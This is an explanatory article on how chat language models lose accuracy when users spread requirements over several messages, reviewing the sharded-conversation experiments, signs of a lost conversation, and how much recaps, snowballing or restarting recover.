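# Restarting a conversation with all requirements restated, or continuing one that has gone wrong

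## What happens when requirements arrive over several messages

The large language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tend to do worse when a user spreads requirements over several messages than when the user gives the same information in one. Many people work this way, opening with a rough request and then adding details such as the format, a condition they forgot or an exception. Once a conversation has gone wrong, it seldom recovers. A user who notices the problem has to choose between correcting the model and starting over.

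Part of the cause is how chat software works. A user's message and the model's reply make up a turn. Each time the user sends a message, the software sends the model the whole transcript, including the model's own replies, and the model produces its next reply from that. This input is called the context. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft Research write the context at turn t as the sequence (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ), where each u is a user message and each a is an assistant reply.

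Every a in that sequence records how the model understood the task at the time. Suppose that early on the model wrongly takes a customer's prepaid balance to be zero, and the user corrects it. Both the mistake and the correction stay in the context, so a later reply can still rely on the mistake. The same researchers call this harm context pollution. They claim that, on average, a model is less likely to reply correctly when it sees the user's messages together with its own earlier replies than when it sees the user's messages alone. The claim applies when the user's messages contain everything the task needs, but fails when the next step depends on a draft or a result that exists only in the model's replies.

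The user can respond in four ways. She can correct the mistake and continue in the same conversation. She can send a recap, which is one more message in that conversation restating all the requirements. She can snowball, which means repeating all earlier requirements in every new message. Or she can restart, which means opening a new conversation with none of the old text in context and sending a consolidated message that states every requirement known so far.

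### The sharded-conversation experiment

Most of the evidence goes back to one experiment. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks with checkable answers, providing the same information either all at once or a piece at a time. The paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* project page.

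The raw material is a complete instruction from an existing benchmark, a standard set of test questions with known answers. One is a school arithmetic problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60 for a fight with his sister; how long will that take? The researchers cut the problem into five pieces, or shards. The first shard always carries the overall goal, here the question of how long Jay needs. Each of the others adds one fact: the sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60, the melting. Together they hold the same information as the original, and after the first one they make sense in any order. (The subject has nothing to do with the snowball remedy.)

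An early answer to this problem can become wrong when a new fact arrives. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour but loses eight to melting, so he needs five hours to reach 60. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will give three hours, which is correct on the facts so far. When a later message mentions the melting, that answer and its working are already in the context.

The researchers made the shards in four steps. First, a language model marked the segments of each instruction, and the researchers dropped any instruction with fewer than three. The model then reworded each segment as a remark someone might make in conversation. To check for lost information, the researchers ran each instruction ten times in its original wording, ten times with all the shards joined in one message, and ten times with the shards joined in shuffled order. They kept an instruction only if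 both joined versions scored at least 80% of what the original scored. Finally, they read every remaining instruction and edited any wording that seemed unnatural.

The user in these conversations is also a language model, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini. It has all the shards and the conversation so far, and at each turn it reveals at most one shard, lightly reworded to fit. If the model under test has just asked how fast the snowballs melt, the simulated user gives the melting rate. The model under test receives only a bare set-up, such as the structure of a database, and no hint that the request is underspecified (missing information needed for a correct answer).

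A separate component sorts each reply into one of seven kinds, including a clarifying question, a refusal and an answer attempt. If a reply contains an answer attempt, the software extracts the answer and scores it. The conversation stops at a correct answer or when the shards run out, and its score is that of its best attempt. This rule favours the longer conversations, because they allow several attempts, while a model that sees the complete instruction gets one. In the conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) report that they inspected conversations by hand and found that the software's components made errors in fewer than 5% of them, and that an error counted against the model under test in fewer than 2% of them.

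The main comparison has three conditions:

- FULL gives the model the original instruction in one message.
- SHARDED reveals the shards over several turns, as above.
- CONCAT joins all the shards into one message, as a list of bullet points.

CONCAT is included to rule out the possibility that performance drops in SHARDED because the rewording lost information. If it had, performance would drop as much in CONCAT. CONCAT is also the closest condition in the experiment to the consolidated message a user would send after a restart.

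The researchers prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks and tested 15 models from eight developers, ranging from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran every combination of model, instruction and condition ten times, which produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000. Four of the tasks (code, database, actions and math) are pass or fail, so a run scores either 0 or 100. Runs on the other two can score anywhere from 0 to 100.

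### How far the scores fell

All 15 models did worse in SHARDED than in FULL on practically every task. The only exception in the published scores is Cohere's Command-A model, which scored negligibly higher on table captions in SHARDED (27.9) than in FULL (27.7). The scores averaged over the models are as follows.

| Task | What the model has to produce | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
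| Code | A Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database | A query in SQL, a database language | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Actions | Commands to other software, such as a music player | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Math | The answer to a school word problem | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summary | A summary of many documents, with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Laban and colleagues report that average performance falls from 90% to 65%, a difference of 25 points, but they also give the average drop as 39%. The second figure is a relative loss, calculated by dividing the SHARDED score by the FULL score for each model and task. Those ratios average 61%, which makes the average loss 39%.

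The difference between points and percentages explains only part of the gap between 25 points and 39%, since a fall from 90 to 65 is still just 28%. Averaging ratios also gives a low-scoring task as much weight as a high-scoring one. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, fell from 11.6 to 1.6 on summaries, losing only ten points but 86% of its score. The figures 90 and 65 are also not the averages of the published scores, which are about 66 and 40 over all six tasks and about 84 and 49 over the four pass-or-fail tasks. They look more like a strong model's scores on the pass-or-fail tasks, where GPT-4o fell from 93 to 59. The 39% matches the published scores, so it is the safer figure to quote.

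CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so the rewording did little damage, and the loss in SHARDED comes from spreading the requirements over several turns. The 95.1% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers had already discarded instructions that did badly in joined form. But that filter could hardly hide a loss as large as the one in SHARDED.

Models have trouble with very long inputs, but these conversations were probably too short for that to explain the problem. Every task fitted in 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and everything except the summaries typically fitted in 8,000.

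Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the point more directly. They took finished SHARDED conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. Over 264 conversations, the score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the filler to match the length of the original replies, the score rose by 0.068, so the content of the old replies did the harm and their length made no measurable difference. Over nearly 3,000 conversations, however, the same replacement raised the score by only 0.027 on average, because it improved some conversations and made others worse. On this evidence, context pollution explains only part of the loss.

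### Aptitude and unreliability

An average score hides something that matters a good deal to a user deciding whether to try again. A model might fail the same instruction every time, or it might fail half the time. Laban and colleagues separate the two by looking at the spread over repeated runs. If N runs of one instruction yield the scores S₁ to S_N, then:

- average performance P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
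- aptitude A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. The researchers compute both for each instruction, then average each across all instructions.

They give an invented example in which two models each attempt ten instructions ten times. The first model solves six of the instructions every time and never solves the other four, so its average is 60, its aptitude 60 and its unreliability 0. The second solves each of nine instructions in six or seven of the ten runs and never solves the last. Its average is also 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. Retrying a failed instruction is therefore quite likely to work with the second model, but never works with the first.

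Real models in SHARDED conversations resemble the second. From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by about 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, from roughly 24 points to roughly 50. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the gap between good and bad runs grew from 14 points to 47. The more able models were also more reliable in FULL, but all 15 were about equally unreliable in SHARDED. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, the two models that generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, did no better than the rest.

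Models therefore mostly keep the ability to do the task, but a given conversation is less likely to succeed. Its success depends heavily on the early turns, when models often guess at missing details, answer too soon and then build on that answer.

A test of temperature, the setting that controls how random the wording is, fits this account. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability in FULL from 17.8 to 2.8. In SHARDED, with the simulated user also at 0, unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 29.7. A little variation remains in practice even at 0, and a one-token difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

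### How many messages it takes

Giving one fact per message is an extreme case, so Laban and colleagues also varied the size of the pieces. They took 31 instructions that each divide into eight shards and merged the shards to make versions with every number of pieces from eight down to one, the complete instruction. Only the number of pieces changed between versions of a task. They ran the test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

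Most of the decline in performance came with the second message. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with the complete instruction to 49 with the same instruction in two pieces. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability rose from 32 to 45, and its aptitude fell from 90 to 68. Laban and colleagues conclude that the size of the pieces makes little difference to reliability and that only giving everything at once helps. This is a little too strong for GPT-4o, whose unreliability kept rising and reached 71 at eight pieces.

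The researchers acknowledge that the instructions in this test were harder than average. They divide into eight shards, while the average instruction in the main experiment has three to five. Half of an eight-shard instruction is already a complicated message with a lot missing, so a simple request split across two messages may lose much less reliability. The test shows that even a short conversation can go wrong, but not that a second message always lowers reliability by 30 points.

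The kind of task matters more than the number of messages. Laban and colleagues added a seventh task, translating a German document into English as the user supplies it two sentences at a time. Neither of the two models tested performed worse this way, and GPT-4o scored somewhat higher in SHARDED (40.9) than in FULL (35.9). Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation and leaves the earlier part intact, whereas a new condition on a database query can change the whole query. The researchers expect trouble when the model has to compose something, the request contains several requirements, and each new requirement can alter the entire answer. This is a hypothesis from seven tasks, but it gives users a reasonable first test of whether to worry.

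### Newer models

The 15 models date from 2024 and 2025, and all have successors. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban and his team had repeated the six tasks on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6. The average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20%.

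These figures come second-hand from a short news item, and the two percentages may not be strictly comparable. The Decoder says the retest compared SHARDED with CONCAT, while the 39% compares SHARDED with FULL. Against CONCAT, the 2025 loss would have been about 36%, so the improvement would have been smaller.

Li and colleagues ran a fuller replication, testing five models on 627 sharded instructions from the same six kinds of task. On their scale from 0 to 1, the gap between FULL and SHARDED was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Scores again fell sharply on database queries and actions, and they fell least on summaries.

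Luna's loss of 14 points in the replication can't be compared directly with the average loss of 26 points in the 2025 scores, because the replication produces smaller gaps. GPT-4o took both tests and lost about 28 points in the original but only 19 in the replication. Unlike the original, the replication used temperature 0, did not repeat runs for the main comparison, and scored only the last answer. Within the replication, Luna lost less than GPT-4o, which is consistent with the retest. But without repeated runs, the replication can't show whether newer models have become steadier from one run to the next.

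Other groups have applied the method in new settings. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies it to questions whose answers require combining several facts, and the drop appears both when the model works from memory and when a search system supplies documents. *SCB* (2026) applies it to models that listen and speak. All the commercial systems in that study scored lower in SHARDED than in CONCAT, by 5.0 to 25.3 points. Oddly, GPT-4o Realtime still scored higher in SHARDED (76.6%) than with the original instruction in FULL (70.0%), so the choice of baseline can affect the size of the loss and, in this case, whether there is a loss at all.

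Training can also reduce this weakness. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), researchers taught small open models to wait until the request was complete before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B's SHARDED accuracy rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. Any measurement of the accuracy lost in multi-turn conversations therefore applies only to the models tested at the time, and newer models will probably lose less on some tasks.

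### What simulated users leave out

Almost all of these numbers come from simulated conversations with no human participants. Laban and colleagues present their simulation as a way to study how models behave, and don't claim that it represents how people behave. They think real losses are probably larger, because the simulated conversations are orderly. The goal is clear from the first message, each turn adds something new and relevant, and by the last turn the model has all the information it needs to answer a question that is certain to have an answer. Real people misunderstand terms, wander off the subject, lose patience or ask for things that nobody can supply. They also change their minds, which would probably make the drop steeper, according to The Decoder. The scoring rule is another reason to expect larger losses, since it credits the best of several attempts.

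This is also open to doubt. Laban and colleagues concede that the shards are unrealistically small and might even count as adversarial. They reply that larger pieces hurt performance similarly in the gradual test, but that test used unusually hard instructions.

The simulated user hardly ever objects, which is a more serious omission for anyone deciding whether to correct a model or restart. It moves on to the next fact whether the last reply was sensible or absurd. Laban and colleagues noticed an occasional remark like "No, I want…", but their prompt did not ask for such remarks. The 39% therefore measures what happens when requirements keep arriving and nobody points out the mistakes. A user who corrects each error at once might lose less. The tasks also use only English text and have answers that a program can check, so the same figure may not apply to a short story or a difficult letter.

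Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses patients' actual questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average mark fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. But a follow-up is a different question and may be harder.

The same difficulty affects *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that operate other software during a dialogue. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, but the researchers warn that their scoring method may contribute to the difference. Sharding avoids this problem because the task is identical in every condition, although the user in a sharded conversation never complains.

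## Signs that a conversation is lost

Researchers can tell that a simulated conversation has failed because every task has a known answer. A user seldom has one and must judge from the conversation itself. Laban and colleagues searched the logs of their main experiment for what low-scoring conversations had in common, and they describe four patterns that a user might also notice. These patterns are correlations. The researchers did not test the effect of forcing a model to answer early or write at length, so a pattern may be a cause of the failure or a result of it.

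### A full answer before the request is complete

Laban and colleagues grouped the code and maths conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. The mean score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and it rose with each later fifth, to 40.5, 51.7, 60.4 and 64.4. The comparison excludes the other four tasks because the models usually attempted an answer to those in the first turn.

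All 15 models scored higher when their first answer came in the last fifth of the conversation than when it came in the first fifth. Three of them scored highest when it came in the fourth fifth, including DeepSeek's R1, which scored 66.4 there and 50.2 in the last. The researchers suspect that guesses in early answers cause the low scores.

Some of the difference may come from the method. If the researchers counted only the turns that took place, any first attempt that succeeded automatically went into the last group, because a correct answer ends the conversation and makes that turn the last. They also did not match the groups for difficulty, and some hard problems may also invite an early guess. The scoring rule credits the best attempt, which narrows the difference.

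Experiments that change the model's behaviour are better evidence of cause, and their results are mixed. The first stage of training in *Found in Conversation* taught Llama 3.1 8B to wait, but raised its SHARDED maths accuracy only from 44.7% to 55.6%, about two fifths of the way to its CONCAT score of 71.5%. The training also included correct final answers, so waiting may not account for the whole gain.

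Telling a model to wait has much less effect. The same researchers added such a rule to the instructions of five small models, and accuracy fell in three and rose in two. Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask. Its average score over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2, but it gained nearly seven points on code and lost six on actions.

When Li and colleagues blanked out the model's earlier replies, scores rose by 0.223 out of 1 on actions but fell by 0.133 on code. The drop on code is harder to fit with the theory, because earlier drafts of a program seem to have helped more than they hurt, even though code is one of the two tasks where early answers went with low scores. An early answer alone is therefore a poor reason to restart, though it is a good reason to check what the model has assumed.

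### Answers that grow with each revision

In SHARDED conversations, a model's first program, database query or summary was about as long as the one it wrote in FULL. Later attempts got longer, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers in FULL and CONCAT. Laban and colleagues call this answer bloat. They measured only the answer itself, not any explanation around it.

This could happen in one of their database tasks, where the user first asks for large stores and only later explains that a large store is one with more products than average. Suppose the model's first query had selected stores by floor area. A good revision would replace the floor-area condition with one based on the number of products, while a bloated revision would include both.

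A longer answer can also be reasonable, because more requirements may need more code. Comparing final answers mostly avoids this problem, since the requirements by the end of the conversation are the same as in FULL. But only conversations that keep failing reach a tenth or eleventh attempt, and those probably involve harder tasks, which need longer answers anyway.

Laban and colleagues also compared only the correct answers. Programs averaged 850 characters in SHARDED and 668 in FULL, a difference of 27%, and queries were 14% longer in SHARDED. Task selection is unlikely to explain the extra length, because the tasks that models solve in SHARDED are probably the easier ones, which should have shorter solutions. A bloated answer can still be right, so users can learn more from what the model added than from the answer's length. A condition, column or paragraph that nobody asked for is probably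 left over from an old guess.

### Neglect of the middle messages

The summary task shows which messages a model draws on, because the user adds new documents at each turn and the model has to cite them. In second-turn summaries, 48% of citations went to documents from the first turn and 49% to those from the second. In eighth-turn summaries, 20% went to documents from turn 8 and 13% to those from turn 1, but 8% each to those from turns 2 and 3. An even split would have given each turn about 12%.

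Models' neglect of the middle turns may have little to do with conversation. Laban and colleagues point out that models also tend to neglect the middle of a single long input, so a long consolidated message could have the same problem. The better models showed the effect less. The finding is about documents, and the researchers did not count how often a model dropped a condition the user stated in the third message.

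An easy check is for the user to pick a requirement from her second or third message and look for it in the latest answer.

### Long replies

For each instruction, Laban and colleagues ranked each model's ten conversations by average reply length and divided them into five groups of two, from shortest replies to longest. The mean scores for three of these groups were as follows.

| Task | Shortest replies | Middle fifth | Longest replies |
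|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 55.3 | 48.9 | 42.5 |
| Database | 43.8 | 37.3 | 31.3 |
| Math | 62.9 | 62.1 | 56.1 |
| Data-to-text | 25.0 | 24.0 | 21.8 |
| Summary | 15.4 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| Actions | 41.5 | 54.2 | 50.8 |

The conversations with the longest replies scored lowest on five tasks. The exception was Actions, where those with the shortest replies scored lowest.

This comparison is better controlled than the one for early answers, because each model is compared only with itself on the same instruction. The researchers suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which confuse the model later. But failure can also raise the average reply length, because a conversation that fails goes on for more turns and its answers grow as it continues. Short replies are also often clarifying questions, so reply length is partly another measure of early answering.

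This is the least practical of the four signs for a user, because she sees only one conversation and has no other runs of the same request to compare it with. Some models also write more than others regardless of how the conversation is going. In the experiment, the two reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average than those of the other models.

### The rule of two failed corrections

Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's programming assistant Claude Code, advises users to clear the conversation and write a more specific prompt once they have corrected the model more than twice on the same issue. Later, the guide sets the limit at two failed corrections, so it's unclear whether a third is worth trying.

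Anthropic claims that a clean session with a better prompt almost always does better than a long one full of corrections, but it gives no measurements. A user who follows this advice both clears the old context and writes a prompt that includes what she has learned, so either change could be responsible for the improvement. The limit of two corrections comes from a habit that has worked for the company's engineers and other users, and nobody has measured it as a threshold. Laban and colleagues report similar folk advice among users of Cursor, another programming tool, to start new conversations whenever possible.

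The nearest measurement concerns models that repair their own programs. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tested 18 models on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, and let each model try again after a failure. They describe the results with an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

Here E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, E₀ is the effectiveness of the first attempt, and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every ln 2/λ attempts. For Microsoft's Phi-4, λ is 0.768, so effectiveness halves in slightly less than one attempt and falls by 78% after two. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ is 0.462, so effectiveness falls by 60% after two attempts. Adnan and Kuhn report that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

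This is limited support for the rule because the problems that remain after two attempts are the hardest ones, so further attempts would help less even if the failed ones did no harm. Most of the models are also old or small. The curve fitted GPT-4 poorly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all the problems before there were enough attempts to fit one. A person who explains what is wrong may also give the model more useful information than an error message does.

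A better justification for the rule is that when a model repeats a mistake the user has just pointed out, she knows that the right information is in the context and that the model isn't using it. This is more direct evidence than any of the patterns in the logs. The reasoning only applies to corrections of the same mistake, because three remarks about three different things may just mean that the user is still working out what she wants.

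### Why turns and tokens are poor triggers

The number of turns is a poor sign that a conversation is lost, although restarting after a fixed number would be simpler. In the test that divided the same instructions into more and more pieces, most of the drop in reliability had occurred by the second message. A ten-turn limit would come far too late for such a conversation, and it would interrupt a translation that was going well.

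Token counts are also a weak sign that a conversation is lost. Claude Code automatically condenses a conversation when it approaches the maximum length the model can read, but the short conversations in the experiment would not get close to that limit. Anthropic warns that performance falls as the context fills up, so length is still worth watching in a long programming session.

Li and colleagues looked for the replies that did harm. They took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than in FULL, replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged", and replayed the user's later messages. At least one replacement improved the final score in 151 of the conversations (63.7%). This figure probably overstates how often a single reply does harm, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and outcomes vary by chance. When they repeated 60 of the replacements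 with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

On average, 57.6% of the reply replacements in a conversation changed nothing and 10.8% lowered the score. The effect of replacing a reply had almost no correlation with its distance from the final message (−0.005), so a user can't assume that the damage is either recent or old. Software can monitor a model's uncertainty or run a separate error detector, but a user in a chat window can judge only from the text.

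### Failures that a restart does not cure

A wrong answer looks much the same whatever caused it. Anthropic suggests asking whether the context was too noisy, the prompt too vague or the task too big for one pass. The user may also have given the model a wrong fact. Restarting removes the noisy context but leaves the other problems in place.

To find out whether her request is still incomplete, the user can list everything she has asked for and check whether a stranger could answer correctly from that list alone. If a fact is missing, like the melting in the snowball problem, the model will just have to guess again in a new conversation.

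Asking the model whether it has enough information is less dependable. *Found in Conversation* tested this by letting a model answer only after a judge ruled the information sufficient. With Llama 3.1 8B as its own judge, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 4.4%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, accuracy fell for all five models tested. These are small or old models, and newer ones may judge better.

It can also be hard to tell a lost conversation from an incomplete request. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that models are able to do these tasks, and that the main problem is a mismatch between what users express and how models interpret it. As evidence, it reports that rewriting the user's input recovers much of the lost performance. On this view, some lost conversations began with a request that the model could reasonably read in another way. The stranger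 test should catch some of these requests if the user asks what else her words could mean.

When the model gets a fact wrong, the user can check the names and figures in her own messages against their source, and then see whether the model's answer follows from what she wrote. If she gave a wrong figure and the answer follows from it, the mistake is hers, and restating the figure in a new conversation will reproduce it. Correcting it in the same conversation may be enough. *Found in Conversation* includes a small trial in which the simulated user gave false values, such as $250 for a pair of shoes, and later corrected them, in this case to $320. Accuracy was 69.5% over 200 conversations, against 71.0% on the same problems without the false values. But this trial used the Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had trained to wait. An ordinary model might already have built an answer on the $250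 before the user corrected it.

A task may be too hard for the model. The user can check this by sending a consolidated message in two or three separate new conversations. If the runs are independent, a model that solves a complete request 80% of the time will fail three times in a row in less than 1% of cases (0.2³ = 0.008), and a model that solves it half the time will do so in 12.5%. Three failures are therefore fairly strong evidence that the task is beyond the model, and the user should break the task up or try a stronger model. A single failure is weak evidence of this. Summaries of many documents may be too hard in this way, since the models in the main experiment scored poorly on them even with everything in one message.

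A conversation is probably lost if the request is complete, the facts are right and the model can do the task in a new conversation. Li and colleagues' replacement test, which blanks out the model's earlier replies, gives a rough idea of how common this is among failures. Of 595 failed conversations on the pass-or-fail tasks, all of which had reached the user's last message, 303 (51%) succeeded in the test. But 195 of 1,329 successful conversations (15%) failed in it, so a new answer can be better or worse than the old one, and some of the 303 may have succeeded by luck.

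## How much each remedy recovers

Laban and colleagues tested two ways of restating requirements inside a conversation, recap and snowball. Recap recovered about half of the performance that models lost when the requirements arrived piecemeal, and snowball recovered less. Giving all the requirements in a single message recovered more than 90% of the loss. This is the closest estimate of what restarting would recover, but it is probably too high because nobody in the experiment restarted a conversation that had gone wrong.

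### Recap and snowball as tested

One conversation from the experiment shows the kind of failure a remedy has to fix. The user asked for the total calories in Andrew's pastries and supplied the facts over five more messages. Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, and each mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one. A normal cinnamon roll has 600 calories and a normal muffin has 450, so the correct total is 85,000. Llama 3.1 8B answered the first message by inventing four other pastries, including a chocolate croissant, and was still adjusting their calories in its fourth reply. Its last reply gave 45,000, which covers only the muffins.

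If the user then sent a recap, the croissant would still be in the context above it. Laban and colleagues produced the recap scores by running each of their finished SHARDED conversations for one more turn.

With the researchers' snowball template, the user's third message about the pastries would look like this:

> Just to reiterate:
> - work out the total calories in Andrew's pastries
> - he made 200 mini cinnamon rolls
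>
> Also,
> he baked 300 mini blueberry muffins

Snowballing changes almost every message, so the researchers simulated these conversations from the start. Both conditions repeat the simulated user's own wording, whereas CONCAT uses the shards the researchers had edited.

The test covered GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the four pass-or-fail tasks, with each of 415 instructions run ten times. In the table below, the share of the loss recovered is (score − SHARDED) / (FULL − SHARDED).

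| Condition | GPT-4o-mini score | Share of loss recovered | GPT-4o score | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 86.8 | 100% | 93.0 | 100% |
| CONCAT | 84.4 | 93% | 90.9 | 94% |
| RECAP | 66.5 | 44% | 76.6 | 52% |
| SNOWBALL | 61.8 | 31% | 65.3 | 18% |
| SHARDED | 50.4 | 0% | 59.1 | 0% |

After a recap, GPT-4o still failed 23% of the time, compared with 9% when it received everything in one message.

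Laban and colleagues report that snowball recovers 15–20% of the loss from FULL to SHARDED. That fits GPT-4o but not GPT-4o-mini, which recovered 31%. They may instead have averaged the percentage increases in the SHARDED score, which were 23% for GPT-4o-mini and 10% for GPT-4o, for an average of 17%.

The researchers published only average scores for recap and snowball, so it's unclear whether either makes a model more consistent from one run to the next. Putting all the requirements in a single message does make it more consistent. In the main experiment, average unreliability was about 26 points in CONCAT, almost as low as in FULL.

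### What the recap score includes

A recap gives the model one more attempt than it had in SHARDED. Laban and colleagues normally score a conversation by its best attempt, and they don't state a different rule for recap. If that rule applies, a recap can never lower a score, so the whole gain comes from conversations that had failed. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of conversations before the recap and 23.4% after it, so the recap corrected 43% of the failures. For GPT-4o-mini, it corrected 32%.

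A new conversation would probably recover more. GPT-4o failed in 9.1% of CONCAT runs. Even if all those failures were on cases that had also failed in SHARDED, CONCAT would have recovered 78% of the SHARDED failures. The same calculation for GPT-4o-mini gives 69%.

The researchers may instead have scored only the model's reply to the recap. If so, 76.6 is GPT-4o's accuracy on that reply, 14 points below its accuracy in CONCAT. Recap scores lower than a single complete message under either rule.

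It is also unclear what the recap message contained. In the main text of the conference version, Laban and colleagues write that it told the model its earlier solutions were incorrect, listed the requirements and asked for another try. In the appendices, they mention only the restatement. In the version they released in May 2025, which has the same scores, they define recap as a SHARDED conversation followed by a CONCAT turn and don't mention telling the model it was wrong.

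If the message did include that notice, the recap scores measure the combined effect of a correction and a restatement, and restating alone might achieve less. The snowball scores give some reason to suspect this. By the last message of a snowball conversation, the user has restated every requirement, as in a recap, and has also given reminders along the way. If only restating mattered, snowball should do at least as well as recap, but it scored 4.7 points lower with GPT-4o-mini and 11.3 points lower with GPT-4o. The extra attempt, the notice of error or both may account for much of recap's advantage. A condition that simply asked the model to try again would have settled the question, but the experiment didn't include one.

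The experiment also did not test the most common remedy, in which the user corrects one mistake and carries on. The recap is the closest remedy it did test. A correction that leaves the other requirements scattered over earlier messages would probably recover no more than a recap does.

Laban and colleagues call recap unrealistic because it comes after the last requirement, and nobody in a real conversation knows in advance which message will be the last. This is a fair objection for software that has to decide when to recap, but it matters less for a user who has just seen a wrong answer, because she can restate everything then. But if she later thinks of another requirement, she is back to adding facts one at a time.

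### The cost of snowballing

Snowballing takes a lot of text because each message repeats all the earlier requirements. If a user adds one requirement per message and each is one unit long, n requirements take 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 units of text. Four requirements take 10 units and eight take 36.

The model also reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn, so the repetition adds up faster in the text it processes than in the text the user writes. The table counts only the user's text, for eight requirements. The two rows that add a remedy assume that the user first gave all eight one at a time.

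| How the user gives eight requirements | Text she sends | Text the model processes over all turns |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 8 | 8 |
| One per message | 8 | 36 |
| One per message, then a restart | 16 | 44 |
| One per message, then a recap | 16 | 52 |
| Snowball | 36 | 120 |

Someone typing in a chat window can do most of this by copying and pasting. The last column matters more to a company that pays by the token, although counting the model's replies, which are usually longer than the user's messages, would make the differences between the multi-turn rows look smaller.

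Snowballing takes more than twice as much text as a recap and recovered less with both models. Its one advantage is that the user doesn't have to notice that anything has gone wrong. It also has a weakness that couldn't show up in the experiment, because the simulated users never changed their minds. Someone who raises her budget halfway through would repeat the old figure in every later message unless she edited the list.

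### CONCAT as an estimate of a restart

CONCAT resembles a restart, but a user who restarts is in a worse position than the researchers were, for several reasons.

A user restarts because a conversation has failed, so her request is more likely than average to be hard. The CONCAT average covers every instruction in the set, including those the model would have solved anyway. The researchers also checked and edited their text, and discarded instructions that did badly in joined form. In the May 2025 version, they add that an opening line told the model to take all the bullet points into account. A user restating her requirements works from memory and may leave out something she mentioned six messages ago.

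A user who restarts has seen how the model misread her and can add a sentence that rules out the misreading, while the CONCAT messages contained no such hints. On balance, though, the 93% and 94% are better read as what a careful restart could recover than as what a typical one does.

The share also depends on the task. Across all 15 models, CONCAT recovered about 99% of the loss on actions, 97% on maths and 87% on database queries, but only 70% on code. It hardly helped some models on code. Llama 3.3 70B scored 72.0 in FULL, 52.7 in CONCAT and 51.6 in SHARDED, so nearly all of its loss came from the rewording rather than the number of messages. OpenAI's o3 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 86.4, 87.2 and 53.0.

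One likely reason is that the original programming problems specify the function the model has to write, including its inputs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reused the sharded versions and found that they don't always include these details. Models sometimes wrote a program that waited for typed input when the test expected a function. Restarting can't recover the missing details if the new message leaves them out too.

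For some tasks, there is no lost performance to recover. In the translation test, GPT-4o did no better in CONCAT than in SHARDED, so restarting would have wasted the user's time.

None of these experiments had a person restart a conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users to start again with a consolidated message, but they base that advice on the CONCAT scores and anecdotes from programmers.

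### Joining the user's own messages

The easiest way to write a consolidated message is to paste all the old messages together. *Agentic Context Management* tests something close to this on newer models, under the name Concat User. The paper describes this as joining the shards back into one message. The name suggests that the researchers joined the simulated user's actual messages, and the low score on the full database set, described below, fits that reading.

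They first tried it with GPT-5-mini on problems that they had picked for being difficult. Scores are percentages from a single run.

| Task | Problems | Ordinary conversation | Joined message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 20 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Code | 19 | 15.8 | 68.4 |
| Database | 25 | 4.0 | 32.0 |
| Actions | 23 | 34.8 | 87.0 |

These are large gains, but the samples are tiny. On maths, the difference is four problems.

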